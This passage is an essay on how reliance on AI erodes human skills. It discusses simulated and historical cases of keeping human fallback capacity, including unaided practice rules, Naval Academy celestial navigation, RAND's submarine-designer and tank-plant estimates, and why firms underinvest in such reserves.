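*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a different model, in which people's capacity to adapt, once it falls below a certain level, keeps falling to zero even after they stop using AI. Retraining, apprenticeships and protected practice can raise it back above that level. A society below that level would therefore not regain its skills by switching off its AI and waiting, but it might if it taught them.

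### Keeping people in practice

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule that people must do some of their work without AI. With AI at 90% of expert ability and unavailable 5% of the time, skill settled at 0.159 without the rule. When people did a fifth of their tasks unaided, or about one day's work a week, it settled at 0.305, which is almost twice as high but still less than a third of full skill. The main benefit would be faster recovery after the AI failed. With the paper's usual values, people starting from 0.305 would reach half of full skill in about 16 time units, compared with 32 for people starting from 0.159.

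The paper estimates that people lose about 20% of their output on days without AI, or 4% of a week's output. The loss could be much larger. If people produced five times as much with AI as without it, each day without AI would reduce that day's output by 80% and the week's by 16%.

A profession would lose less output if a small group worked without AI all the time than if everyone practised without it one day a week. If the group were 2% of the profession, and AI again made everyone else five times as productive, the loss would be 1.6% of output. After an AI failure, if the group grew fivefold every three years, it would make up half the profession in six years. Weekly practice for everyone would lose ten times as much output, but with α at 0.54, the profession would be back to half of full skill in about a year and a half. The small group would be the better choice for a skill with a ten-year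 buffer but of little use for one with a two-year buffer.

Lambiotte gives another reason to concentrate skill in people who work without AI. In one set of simulations, where 70% of people started out using AI, skill held by non-users did about three times as much to return the population to independent work as the same amount held by users. This was because the users' skills kept fading until they stopped using AI.

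Keeping a skill alive can take very little time. The US Naval Academy teaches about 1,000 students a year celestial navigation in three hours of classes each, a total of 3,000 student hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's working time. According to Arneson, nearly 600 students also see it in use each summer on existing training cruises. The Academy's offshore sailing team uses celestial navigation in a race to Bermuda, relying on satellites only for the first 50 miles. The classes don't make anyone a navigator, but they give the Academy a reason to keep instructors, textbooks and sextants, which make it easier to revive the skill.

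Submarine designers cost far more to keep, but RAND found that keeping them would save more than it cost. Keeping 800 people at Electric Boat would make the next design about 10% cheaper than letting them go and rebuilding the workforce. At the other yard, Newport News, keeping 1,050 would save 36%. The savings at Electric Boat would rise to about 30% if the next design didn't start until 2018, because a longer gap would leave more to rebuild.

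RAND based its workforce model on data from the two shipyards, which stood to gain if the Navy paid them to keep staff. To keep designers occupied, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, suggest having them improve the existing class or draw up submarines that the Navy might never build, but warn that this may not preserve skills as well as designing a real one. They also recommend spending $30 million to $35 million a year to keep submarine designers at one of the Navy's own research centres. RAND's earlier report for Britain, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005), similarly recommended keeping a core of designers whenever there was little work.

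These savings depend on the Navy being almost certain to need another submarine. If there were only a small chance that anyone would need a skill again, it could easily be better to let it lapse and pay to rebuild it if necessary.

Keeping a whole factory open also costs much more than keeping a few hundred designers. In 2012 the US Army wanted to stop work for about three years at the plant in Lima, Ohio, that upgrades its Abrams tanks. According to *The Army's tank trap* (2012), the Army expected to pay about $600 million to close and restart the plant, and about $3 billion to keep it running. The $3 billion would have paid for tanks as well as skills, but the Army said it didn't need the tanks yet. *Army Secretary Favors ‘Third-party’ Approach to Engage Congress* (Vergun, 2013) reported that RAND had estimated that closing and reopening the plant would cost only $342 million.

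General Dynamics, which runs the plant, disagreed with the Army. It estimated that restarting the plant would cost $1.6 billion and keeping it open would cost $1.3 billion, according to the Lexington Institute's *Shutting Down Army Tank Plant May Be A Bad Idea*. The company had an obvious interest in keeping the plant open, but the institute points out that the Army had never closed and restarted such a plant, so the Army's estimate could have been too low. Neither estimate was tested, because Congress kept paying for tanks.

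### Who would pay

A trained reserve can be worth its cost to a country even if it is a poor investment for an employer. An accountant who learns to work without software can take that skill to another firm. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that firms in a competitive market will not pay for training that is equally useful elsewhere, and that workers pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. But while AI does the work well, employers have little reason to pay more to someone who can do it unaided, so workers have little reason to pay for the training either.

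In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm that can give some of its work to a person who is worse at it than the AI. This lowers output today but leaves the firm with someone better able to take over if the AI fails. If workers can change jobs but care little about what a job teaches them, the firm gives them less practice than it would if they couldn't leave. If they care a great deal, the firm may offer more practice to attract them, but it may then give most of it to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, and less to beginners.

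More reliable AI weakens the firm's reason to keep a fallback, because the firm will need it less often. The firm may also bear only part of the cost of a failure. Suppose a reserve costs €1 million a year and would prevent a loss of €500 million, and there is a 1% chance of needing it each year. The expected loss without the reserve is €5 million a year, so the reserve is worth having. But if 90% of the loss would fall on customers, the firm's expected loss is only €500,000 a year, and it would save money by dropping the reserve.

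A reserve like this therefore needs money from someone who would bear more of the loss, or a rule that makes firms pay. The US Navy can justify paying for submarine designers because it is their main customer and would suffer from any delay. Aviation regulators require airline pilots to practise regularly in simulators. Every airline has to pay for this, so none can undercut the others by skipping it.

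Even those with the most to lose may not maintain a skill if they can't see that it is fading, as the managers at AccComp couldn't. The US Coast Guard requires its largest classes of ship to stay proficient in celestial navigation, but according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, most sextants get more attention from "annual property inventories than from watch officers." A ship could pass the inventory even if nobody on board could use its sextant. Recovery also finishes later when the loss is hidden, because nobody starts relearning until someone notices.

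Asking people how quickly they could recover may not help much. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers can be too optimistic about this. Ford therefore works out how long it could manage without each supplier, then more closely questions the ones it could manage without for the least time. A regulator could go further and turn off a firm's AI for a day to see how many of its staff could still do the work. Without such a test, a manager who cuts the reserve can show an immediate saving, but nobody can say how much skill the firm has lost.
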